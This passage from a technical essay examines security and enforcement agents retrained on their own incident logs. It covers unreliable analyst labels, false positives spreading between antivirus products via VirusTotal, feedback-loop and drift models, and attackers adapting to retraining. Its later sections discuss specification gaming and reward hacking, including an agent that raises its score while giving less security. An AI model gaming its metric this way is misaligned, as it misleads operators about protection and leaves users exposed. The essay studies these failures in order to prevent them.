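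These systems classify files and don't investigate alerts, so their numbers are weak evidence about language-model agents. But an operator who retrains an enforcement agent on closed alerts that nobody reviewed is also using self-training, probably with fewer precautions than the malware researchers took.

### How reliable analysts' labels are

Human review adds little protection if reviewers simply follow the agent. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false all-clear from the agent missed far more malicious emails than analysts working unaided. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement at a working security centre. An AI companion gathered evidence and drafted reports, while analysts made the final decision and had instructions to treat its output as decision support. Before other analysts received it, two embedded researchers used it until they were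 comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. That is a sensible test for a labor-saving tool, but labels are less likely to correct the agent's errors when analysts rely heavily on its drafts.

Analysts also make mistakes without any AI. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace, using their usual tools. The analysts got 83% of the verdicts right, including 41 of 48 on the false alarms and 19 of 24 on the real threats. Three of the 12 called it a false alarm when a computer had tried to contact an attacker's control server. A majority vote would have been right on all six cases, but few security teams can have 12 people look at one alert.

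The analysts' explanations were much worse than their verdicts. Of the 57 explanations they wrote for correct verdicts, only 22 gave a valid reason. One case involved a flood of traffic to a web address that Windows uses to test its internet connection. Nine analysts correctly dismissed it, but only two identified the address as the reason, and many of the others mentioned how regular the traffic was. An agent that learned from those explanations might conclude that regular traffic is harmless, although malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals. This is a particular danger for systems like Microsoft's, which turn an analyst's written reason into a lesson.

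Moosmann and colleagues class the Windows case as a false positive, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found the same ambiguity when they interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security centres for *99% False Positives*. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's figure for his own team's alarms. They attribute most alarms called false positives to "benign triggers", another interviewee's term for cases where the rule correctly detects activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for.

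One practitioner's tools kept correctly flagging vulnerable versions of Java at companies that had a lot of them. He also had a customer who sold drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. An analyst might close both kinds of alert as false positives, but an agent should learn different lessons from them. The drop table alarms came from a poor rule. The Java alerts were accurate, and an agent that learns to ignore them everywhere could also ignore them at a company that wants to know about vulnerable Java.

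Pressure on analysts also affects the labels. One interviewee said that analysts who serve outside customers are mostly afraid of failing to raise an alarm, so they raise a lot of them "to be on the safe side". *REFINE* (2026), which describes the system that rewrites its own rules, accepts that analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently because their contexts or standards differ. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce an organisation's habits, but high agreement with the labels then shows only that the agent has learned those habits.

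Even careful labeling leaves some disagreement. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident-response agents, five experienced security engineers labeled simulated cases, and a second engineer reviewed each one. They disagreed on at least one point in roughly 8% of cases, and agreed on 94.2% of the basic verdicts of threat or false alarm. That is good agreement, but when threats are rare, even small error rates can spoil the labels. In the running example, analysts receive about 100 false alarms and 18 real threats a day. If they mistakenly confirm five of the false alarms and make no other mistakes, 22% of the day's confirmed threats are false alarms.

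### Labels copied between products

A security product can also copy a competitor's mistake. The website VirusTotal collects many antivirus products' verdicts on suspicious files and shares the files with security companies. If ten products label a file malicious, another company has good reason to examine it. But if nine of the ten copied the other one's verdict, the ten verdicts are no stronger evidence than one.

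In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky set out to demonstrate this. According to its own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, it created 20 harmless files and made its own product falsely detect 10 of them as malicious. Over the next few days, it repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, other companies' products were detecting all 10 falsely labeled files, with up to 14 companies involved.

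Later accounts differ on the details. A Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News mentions only 10 files, and Krebs on Security (2015) attributes those files to a German computer magazine. The magazine had run an earlier test, but it used one file, for which Kaspersky added a false detection at the magazine's request. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged that file. In a 2015 statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Kaspersky again said its own test used 20 files.

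The result is weaker than it sounds. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a response from the rival company ESET, objected that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had only called them "suspicious". Kaspersky admitted that aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that antivirus products use to catch unknown malware, probably explained some of the detections. Its account also leaves out the results for the 10 files without a false label, and those results would have helped to separate copying from coincidence.

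At least two products reportedly went on to flag a trivial new program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET asked whether some company had written a rule against that compiler because of the false detections. Nobody established that this had happened, but if it had, the false labels would have spread to harmless programs that were never part of the test.

Despite the companies' quarrel, researchers from both agreed in a joint note, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives can spread from one company to another and seriously bias comparative tests. In the same year, the independent tester AV-Comparatives reported in its *File Detection Test August 2010* that some of the industry's shared data seemed to be "poisoned" with many clean files listed as common malware. AV-Comparatives removed these files from its test. If they had stayed in, a product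 that wrongly flagged them would have scored better than one that correctly treated them as clean.

A triage agent that can look up files in a shared threat database, as REFINE's agent can, could have the same problem. If the company running the agent also submits the agent's verdicts to that database, a later lookup may return the agent's own mistake as if it were independent confirmation.

### A simple model of amplification

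How much harm a false label does depends on how many new errors it causes. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the agent would make 100 false positives a day even if it never learned from its mistakes. A share *u* of its false positives goes unchallenged and stays in the log as confirmed threats. After the next retraining, each unchallenged one causes *g* additional false positives. If *F<sub>t</sub>* is the daily number after *t* retrainings, then

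$$F_{t+1} = 100 + g\,u\,F_t$$

With *gu* = 0.5, the first 100 errors cause 50 more, those 50 cause another 25, and so on. As long as *gu* is below 1, the additions shrink and the total settles at

$$\frac{100}{1 - gu}$$

| *gu* | At the start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 180 | 244 | 295 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 190 | 271 | 344 | 1,000 |
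| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 100 | 220 | 364 | 537 | no limit |

At 1 or above, the total number of false positives grows until something outside the model stops it. Angry users might force the operator to switch the agent off, or the agent might run out of harmless events to flag. Just below 1, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the long-run total. An operator would have little early warning of this, because after three retrainings the total would be 295 at 0.8 and 344 at 0.9.

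The value of *g* is hard to know, because one wrong label among millions may barely change a model's weights, while one wrong rule could block every login from a branch office. Correct labels on similar harmless events lower *g*. Pombal and colleagues' results can be compared very roughly with the model, because nobody in their simulation challenged a rejection, so *u* was 1. Their false-positive rate roughly tripled after three retrainings on false labels, which is close to the model's figure for *gu* = 0.8. The simulation's four rounds are too few to show whether the rate would have levelled off.

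The model also assumes that a false label affects only the next version of the agent. If the agent kept every false label and each one caused *g* new errors after every retraining, the total would grow by a share *gu* each time and never settle, however small *gu* was. In practice, many of the labels would lead the agent to flag the same events, which would slow the growth. Even so, an agent that keeps every false label would do worse than the table suggests.

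### When missed attacks teach the agent to dismiss

The same process can also make the agent miss more attacks. When it closes an alert about a real attack, the log gains an example that teaches the agent to close similar alerts. In the running example, the agent misses two of 20 threats a day. Almost all of these misses go unchallenged, so *u* is close to 1. If each miss caused an average of 0.5 more after retraining, the number would settle at four a day. If the average were 0.8, it would settle at ten, half of all the threats.

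Only two of the 9,882 closed alerts have wrong labels, but those two make up a tenth of the day's threats. If both came from a kind of attack that the agent always misses, every example of that attack in its log would be mislabeled. Many current agents would start with more misses. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs. If an operator had retrained even the best of them on its own verdicts, about 91 attacks would have been labeled harmless in its training data.

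People can also put false labels in the log. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a detection tool at the American retailer Target flagged the malware in the company's 2013 breach. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. If an operator labeled every ignored alarm harmless, an agent trained on a record like this would learn to ignore the malware too.

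Self-training can make an agent more likely to dismiss alerts even when none of its labels are wrong. Alam and colleagues found that malware changes faster than harmless software, so detectors are less sure when they label something as malware. A system that retrains only on guesses above a fixed confidence level will tend to leave new malware out of its training data and keep harmless programs. Their method, ADAPT, therefore uses a separate, adjustable threshold for each class.

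### Mistaken enforcement at scale, and what appeals correct

In January 2025, Meta said that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. At that rate, even one million removals a day would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. Meta blamed enforcement systems that had grown too complex and acted too readily on minor violations. It did not name retraining as a cause. Mistaken removals left in the training data could have led to more, but Meta's estimate doesn't show whether they did.

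Kaspersky has described a smaller case that did involve false labels. It said in a 2015 statement that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, which led to a number of false-positive incidents that affected Kaspersky itself. This is the company's own claim, and the labels came from outside rather than from an agent's own decisions.

Appeals are one of the few ways to find out that a block was wrong. In the model, they lower *u*, the unchallenged share. If *g* is 1 and appeals cut *u* from 0.8 to 0.4, the long-run total falls from 500 false positives a day to about 167. But this happens only if the operator also corrects the disposition in the log before the next retraining. If the operator restores a customer's account but leaves the old label in place, the agent still learns to block the next customer. Any copies of the label in other companies' products also remain.

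Many wrong blocks never lead to an appeal. Someone whose email is blocked without notice may not know there is anything to contest, and a rejected bank applicant can go to another bank. The people who do appeal aren't a random sample, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the agent's error rate. A skilled fraudster may also win an appeal, in which case the log falsely labels a correct block as a mistake.

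Appeals don't correct missed attacks, because the victim often doesn't know about them and the attacker has no reason to complain. If successful appeals are the only corrections that reach the log, retraining will keep making the agent more lenient, even when missed attacks are its more serious error.

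## How the agent, its adversaries and the rules drift apart

Even an agent that learned from perfect labels would get worse with time, because the events it judges and the rules it enforces keep changing. Suppose an agent screens logins at a company that opens an office in Lisbon. Logins from Portugal, once rare, become routine. Later the security team bans personal laptops, so logins from them that used to be harmless now count as threats. Attackers the agent keeps blocking change how they log in. Employees it keeps blocking by mistake start working from their phones, which fills the log with logins of a kind the agent has hardly seen.

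Each of these changes can make the agent less accurate, and the usual response is to retrain it on newer log entries. Retraining works well for the Lisbon office but less well for the other changes. Concept drift is a change over time in what counts as a threat or in how threats look. Performative drift is a change in the data caused by the agent's own decisions, as with the employees who switched to their phones. The two overlap because attackers often change their methods in response to the agent.

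### Software and users that change on their own

Malware detection has the longest record of decay, although that record mixes ordinary changes in software with deliberate evasion. For years, researchers published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced much of that success to how researchers tested the detectors. Researchers often shuffled apps from all years together, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. The detector had therefore learned from close relatives of the malware in the test, including some that appeared after it.

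Pendlebury and colleagues retested two well-known malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With shuffled data, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Newer studies cover much longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. One of these, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees:

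| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As the detector aged, it missed far more malware, while its false alarms fell by half. A security team that judged it by its alerts would have seen their number fall but not the malware it missed.

The yearly results behind these averages vary widely. The F1 score dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Some of those years also had less malware in the test data, which lowers F1 by itself, so the share of malware missed is the better measure of decay. On an older dataset, the F1 score of the same kind of detector fell only from 0.86 to 0.67 in the following year and stayed near 0.67 for the next four.

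Few operators would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so it matters more how much regular retraining helps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a study of 858,859 apps by a team that includes several of the LAMDA researchers, tested detectors with and without it. A detector trained only on 2013 apps scored 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on 2016–2017 and 0.36 on 2018–2025. Retraining with a method by Chen, Ding and Wagner, which selects up to 400 apps a month for labeling, gave scores of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71 for the same three periods. Another method, CADE, scored 0.92, 0.52 and 0.21 with the same number of labels. CADE's final score was lower than that of the detector that was never retrained, but the two use different kinds of model, so the comparison is loose.

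Retraining can therefore repair much of the decay, but the results depend heavily on the method, and performance still declined with the better one. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also warns that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. All these experiments based their labels on antivirus products' votes on VirusTotal, an outside source that an agent retrained on its own verdicts would not have.

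The studies disagree about how much harmless software changes. Haque and colleagues think their detector's false alarms stayed low because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues measured the change directly and found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 patterns than malware had, especially in code structure. Both could be right, because harmless apps can change a great deal without coming to resemble the malware of 2013. But an agent that treats anything unfamiliar as suspicious would raise more and more false alarms as harmless apps changed. Retraining easily corrects this kind of error, since new examples of harmless activity are plentiful. However, an operator who trains only on recent entries discards the examples of attacks that haven't happened lately, and the agent can lose its ability to detect them. Machine-learning researchers call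 this loss catastrophic forgetting.

Kamol and colleagues also found a sign of decay that doesn't depend on labels. They trained one detector on what an app's files contain, one on what the app does when it runs, and one on how the functions in its code call one another. The detectors' agreement fell from 0.77 on apps from 2014 to below zero by 2024, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An operator could watch for this kind of disagreement long before anyone discovers the missed attacks.

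Language-model agents may decay more slowly because they don't depend on a fixed set of old examples. *Moirae* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that judges apps without training on labeled ones. The team's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from each year from 2017 to 2021, while CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. But the agents caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021. The test may also have the flaw that Pendlebury and colleagues identified, since the training text of a model in use in 2026 probably includes descriptions of malware from 2021. A fairer test would use only apps newer than the model.

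### When the organisation changes what counts as a threat

Sometimes the definition of a threat changes while the events stay the same. In the LAMDA data, an app counts as malware if at least four antivirus products flag it, which gives 369,906 malicious apps. Requiring ten would leave 155,376, or 58% fewer. A detector that learned the first definition would seem to produce many false positives under the second, although neither the detector nor the apps had changed.

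Retraining handles such a change badly unless someone also corrects the old labels. Suppose the company with the login agent bans personal laptops and retrains the agent a month later on 13 months of entries. If employees used these laptops equally often throughout, 12 of every 13 logins from them would still be labeled "harmless", and the agent would probably keep letting them in. Deleting everything from before the ban would also remove a year of examples of every other threat. For a clear change of policy, a written rule is safer than retraining because it takes effect at once and doesn't depend on how many old examples contradict it.

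Labels can also change because people learn more about a case. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research that found antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. An operator who wants to keep up with new threats therefore has to train on the most recent entries, whose labels are the least reliable.

### Adversaries who respond to each update

When attackers adapt, retraining on their latest attacks closes the gap they last used but may do little about the next one. *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026), a symposium paper from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), studies a defender that learns how to retrain. Its controller uses reinforcement learning to maintain a detector that classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious.

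Before each update, the controller receives the detector's accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate. It also receives two measures of the distance between the data the detector has trained on and the full data, along with the difference in each feature's average value. It then chooses one of four ways to retrain. Online learning updates the detector on a random sample of the latest traffic. Active learning has analysts label the cases where the detector's predictions are least certain. Continual learning combines typical and uncertain cases to preserve older knowledge. Pseudo-labeling uses the detector's own high-confidence predictions as labels.

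The controller earns a reward of 10 if the detector's accuracy passes a set target. Otherwise its reward is

$$R = -10\,r + 50\,(\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy})$$

where *r* is the share of the available training data that the update used. If an update raises accuracy from 70% to 80% with a fifth of the data, the reward is −2 + 5 = 3. The formula charges for the amount of data but ignores who labeled it, so an analyst's label costs the same as the detector's own guess.

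Despite that, the controller learned to avoid pseudo-labeling. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same design, reports an average reward of −4.66 for pseudo-labeling and −1.47 for continual learning, compared with 0.15 for online learning and 0.22 for active learning. The controller used pseudo-labeling less and less as its training went on. Random samples worked surprisingly well, even with only 20 cases. Active learning sometimes failed because the detector was overconfident and marked too few cases as uncertain to learn from.

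Rivas and colleagues also removed some of the controller's inputs to see which mattered. In one version, the detector reached 89% accuracy on new data with all the inputs, 87% without the error rates, and 72% without the measures of how the data had changed. Two other versions also lost more accuracy without the change measures than without the error rates, though in one the difference was small. This is encouraging for security teams, because they can measure how traffic has changed without knowing which verdicts were right. They would still need independently labeled cases to train the controller, because its reward depends on accuracy.

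The controller repaired the detector after each attack but couldn't prepare it for the next. Rivas and Piplai tested it against four simulated attackers in turn, which had learned to behave differently from one another:

| Attacker | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 98% |
| Second | 35% | 92% |
| Third | 7% | 88% |
| Fourth | 4% | 92% |

The attackers may have had more freedom than real network traffic allows, and when the researchers restricted them, the damage was generally weaker and less stable. Still, a team that looked only at the last column would have thought its detector was working well.

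Retraining sometimes lowered accuracy as well. In the 2025 experiments, three simulated attackers first reduced accuracy to 64–69% on one dataset. After the defender retrained, new attacks reduced it only to 76–78%. On a second dataset, retraining gave no such protection, and accuracy still fell to 66–68% under attack. Even before the new attacks began, accuracy on that dataset was 80–86%, down from 93–98% before retraining.

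Outsiders who can create log entries can also shift the model, because retraining uses those entries as evidence.

### When the agent's own decisions change the data

Data can shift in response to an agent even if nobody is trying to evade it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative and ask whether repeated retraining under these conditions ever produces a stable model.

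Let *θ* stand for the agent's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and let *D*(*θ*) be the pattern of events and outcomes that appears when the agent runs with those settings. Most machine-learning theory treats this pattern as fixed. Here each retraining finds the settings that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

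*Z* is an event with its outcome, and the loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the agent is about it. The formula chooses the *θ* with the lowest average loss. Three numbers determine whether the process is certain to settle:

- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the settings move. If a change of one unit in the settings never shifts the data by more than 0.3 units, *ε* is 0.3.
- *β*, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change.
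- *γ*, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss can have. If the loss is a bowl with the best settings at the bottom, a high *γ* means steep sides, so a small change in the data barely moves the bottom.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the agent's distance from a stable point, where further retraining would return the same settings, by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, this factor is less than 1 and the agent converges to the stable point. If the factor is 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves with each retraining.

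A stable agent may still be wrong, because its own influence can make the data match its estimates. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can be adapted to an agent that estimates how often a certain kind of login is a threat. Suppose analysts working alone would label 60% of these logins as threats, but the agent sways them to label another 2% of the logins as threats for every 10 points by which its estimate exceeds 50%. With retraining, an agent that starts at 50% will move to 60%, then 62%, then 62.4%, and settle at 62.5%. At that point its estimate matches the log, so more retraining can't reveal that 2.5 points of the result come from the agent's own influence.

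An estimate of 66.7% would have a slightly lower average squared error than 62.5%. The log would then show 63.3%, so the estimate would be more than three points too high, but the outcomes would be further from an even split and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable settings and those with the lowest error are close together when *ε* is small. But both are judged by how well the agent predicts the log, and a log can become more predictable without the company becoming safer.

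### Attackers who move between two channels

In the login example, the agent's influence reinforced its estimate. Attackers usually push the other way, by moving to wherever the agent isn't looking. Suppose a company has two channels, email and chat, and the agent divides its attention between them according to where last period's attacks occurred. Attackers favour the channel that gets less attention. If *x* is the percentage of attention that email receives and *k* is the strength of the attackers' response, then

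$$x_{t+1} = 50 - k\,(x_t - 50)$$

With *k* = 0.8, each 10 points of extra attention on email lowers its share of the attacks by 8 points. The agent starts with 60% of its attention on email:

| Response *k* | Start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 42% | 56.4% | 44.9% | settles at 50% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 38% | 64.4% | 32.7% | swings between 0% and 100% |

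With the stronger response, the swings reach their limits after nine retrainings. From then on, the agent watches only one channel at a time, always the one the attackers have just left. Each update makes sense given the latest data but comes one period too late.

The two cases divide at *k* = 1, as the theory predicts. If the agent chooses *x* by minimising squared error, *β* equals *γ*, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1, and *k* is the sensitivity *ε*.

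An operator could stop the swings by moving attention only halfway towards last period's figures. Even with *k* = 1.2, attention would then go from 60% to 49% and then to 50.1%. Training on the last two periods together would also make it settle, but training on a longer history slows the agent's response to ordinary changes, such as the new office in Lisbon. Halving the step would slow a self-reinforcing loop, such as the amplification of false labels, but would not stop it.

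Real attackers also differ in how closely they follow the agent's attention. If a quarter of the attacks ignored the agent's attention and stayed evenly divided between the channels, the overall response would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the swings would die out. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that outside influences on the data make it easier for retraining to settle. The stable point then moves as the outside world changes, so the agent has to keep following it.

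The example assumes the agent learns about every attack in both channels. Suppose instead that its chance of finding an attack equals the share of its attention on that channel. Even with *k* = 1.2, attention would go from 60% to 47.9%, then 50.4%, and settle near the middle. The log overrepresents attacks in the channel the agent watches more, which nearly cancels the effect of the attackers' move to the other channel. The agent's allocation would look steady and balanced, but it would miss half of the attacks.

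### Which assumptions a real detector breaks

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same settings always produce the same data. New software, new offices and attackers who learn from experience all break this assumption. They also assume that each retraining uses data from the latest settings only, with the true outcomes attached. But a typical incident log mixes entries from many versions of the agent and leaves out the outcomes of most blocked and closed cases.

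The conditions on the loss are just as hard to meet. Large neural networks, including language models, generally have a loss with many local minima instead of one. Decision trees change in jumps, so a little new data can reverse a verdict. Attackers can also respond in jumps. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome flips when the model's setting crosses one-half, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Even when all the conditions hold, the amount of data required for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features, and a security event can have thousands.

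If any one of the three conditions on *ε*, *β* and *γ* fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise says that convergence is then not guaranteed. Many detectors that don't meet the conditions may still settle. Nobody can calculate *γ*/*β* for a typical language-model agent, so the conditions are of little use as a safety test. But an operator can still estimate something like *ε* by checking how much the events changed after the last update, preferably compared with a part of the network where the old version kept running.

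### When more monitoring only adds work

In the two-channel example, attackers changed where they struck but never how often. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), studies enforcement that can also discourage the offence. In its model, a regulator faces a firm that may profit from harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again.

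Because penalties are capped, the model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once the regulator recognises the harm, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may create more work for the regulator without reducing total harm.

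Suppose an agent takes ten days to find and suspend a spammer's account, and the spammer opens another the same day. If the operator doubles the agent's speed, it will suspend about six accounts a month instead of three, but the spammer will still have a working account every day. A dashboard that counts suspensions would show output doubling. The spam stops only when suspensions come fast enough to make new accounts unprofitable. Jin and colleagues find that this speed threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make its redesigns cheaper.

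They also consider cases where people must review whatever the AI flags. When reviewers are already at full capacity, the AI's precision, especially its false-positive rate, matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations. An agent that produces more false positives after retraining itself could therefore weaken enforcement even if it also finds more real threats.

Applying the model to security takes some care, because its regulator commits to a detection technology and doesn't retrain it from a log, and because its firm can be fined. Many attackers, by contrast, are anonymous or abroad and lose little more than an account or a server when an agent catches them, so full compliance seems the least likely of the model's three outcomes.

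Other economic models give more favourable results for enforcement that learns from its own data. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) finds that enforcement which ignores how it generates its own data can sometimes do as poorly as enforcement that uses no data. But it also finds that using data efficiently can deter more offences once the model includes offenders' incentives. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), by the same three economists, argues that an enforcer who needs data has a reason to keep watching, and that this constant vigilance lowers the rate of offences. An enforcement agent has that reason only if its design gives some value to what a check might reveal. An agent that only follows last period's attacks, as in the two-channel example, will stop looking wherever it has recently found nothing.

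## How an enforcement score can be raised without more security

In the spam example, the number of suspensions doubled while the spammer still had a working account every day. That number is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the security an operator wants. Specification gaming means scoring well on such a metric without achieving what it was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking when the metric is also the reward that trains the system.

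An agent can inflate its score without intending to cheat. Retraining strengthens whatever behaviour scored well last time, and operators tend to keep the version with the best figures. A behaviour that raises the score therefore survives just as easily whether or not it improves security.

### How measures come apart from goals

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 cases in which AI systems followed their instructions literally without achieving the intended result. In one, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled and hit the same ones repeatedly.

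Both learning algorithms had worked correctly, and Krakovna and colleagues put the fault in the specification. They warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. So an enforcement score that worked well with one agent could fail with a more capable replacement, even if its formula stayed the same.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

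The regressional form comes from noise. An operator might test 20 retrained versions of an agent on last month's alerts and deploy the one with the best score. That version is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky with that month's alerts. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the expected real advantage when real quality and luck both follow a bell curve. It multiplies the advantage in the score by the share of the variation that comes from real quality. If half the variation is luck, a version that scores ten points above average should be about five points better.

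In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal over an ordinary range but not outside it. Faster human analysts may well be more experienced, for example, but speed is no guide to the quality of an agent that closes every alert in a second.

The causal form arises when someone acts on the measure itself. For example, an operator who hides the incident reporting form lowers the number of reported incidents without protecting anyone, even though companies with few reported incidents may be safer on average. In the adversarial form, another party exploits the measure for its own goals. An attacker who learns that a company judges its agent by the number of blocks could send thousands of worthless connections for the agent to block, while keeping open the one the attacker needs.

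### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. A policy *π* is the agent's complete rule for what to do in each situation, and *J*(*π*) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

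In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

Accuracy is hackable in this sense. In the running example, replacing the agent with one that dismisses every alert raises accuracy from 98.98% to 99.80% but cuts the number of threats caught from 18 to zero.

Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. To maximise it, an agent should escalate an alert only if it is more likely than not to be a real threat, and only about 15% of this agent's escalations are real. Giving missed attacks more weight fixes much of this problem. If one missed attack counts as much as six false alarms, the working agent outscores the one that dismisses everything. An agent that escalated all 10,000 alerts would outscore the working agent only if the weight reached about 4,940, so the operator has a wide range of sensible weights to choose from. Designers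 of simulated network defence make a similar choice when they set penalties. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with penalties such as −2 for a compromised machine and −1 for restoring one. But a weighted score still requires a count of missed attacks, and the incident log records very few of them.

Skalse and colleagues also found that a proxy is almost never unhackable if the agent may use any policy, including policies that act partly at random. Unless the true objective scores all policies equally, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same score.

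A small invented example shows why random behaviour matters:

| Agent | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 10 |
| Careless | 10 | 5 |
| Switched off | 0 | 0 |

With only these three agents, the proxy scores the thorough and careless agents equally, but it never ranks a worse agent above a better one. That changes if we add a fourth agent that works thoroughly 90% of the time and is switched off at random for the other 10%. It averages 9 on both the proxy and the true value. Replacing it with the careless agent raises the proxy from 9 to 10 but cuts the true value from 9 to 5.

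Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent is limited to a short, fixed list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. Limiting the agent to policies that already score close to the maximum, or requiring it to act almost predictably, gives no such guarantee. An operator who chooses among five finished versions of an agent has a short, fixed list, but the operator's own score may not be one of the safe proxies.

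Their example of a cleaning robot illustrates how much a score can leave out. If three rooms matter equally and the reward covers two of them, the robot can't gain reward by doing less valuable work. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. A security score that covers email but ignores cloud services and user accounts has the same weakness.

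The theorem is less worrying than it sounds. It applies to rewards that add up over events, such as accuracy and the number of blocks. It doesn't directly cover precision or average response time, which are ratios. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable if a single bad change of policy exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and training produced reward hacking in five.

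*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability requirement clearly too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from measures unrelated to the goal, and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. For an enforcement agent, one natural level would be the security the previous version provided. A retrained agent that scores higher than its predecessor but provides less security would then count as a case of hacking, whatever other policies might exist.

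### How hard an operator can push a score

A proxy can be useful at first and become harmful as training optimises for it more strongly. Gao and colleagues measured this with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both their scores and the gold scores.

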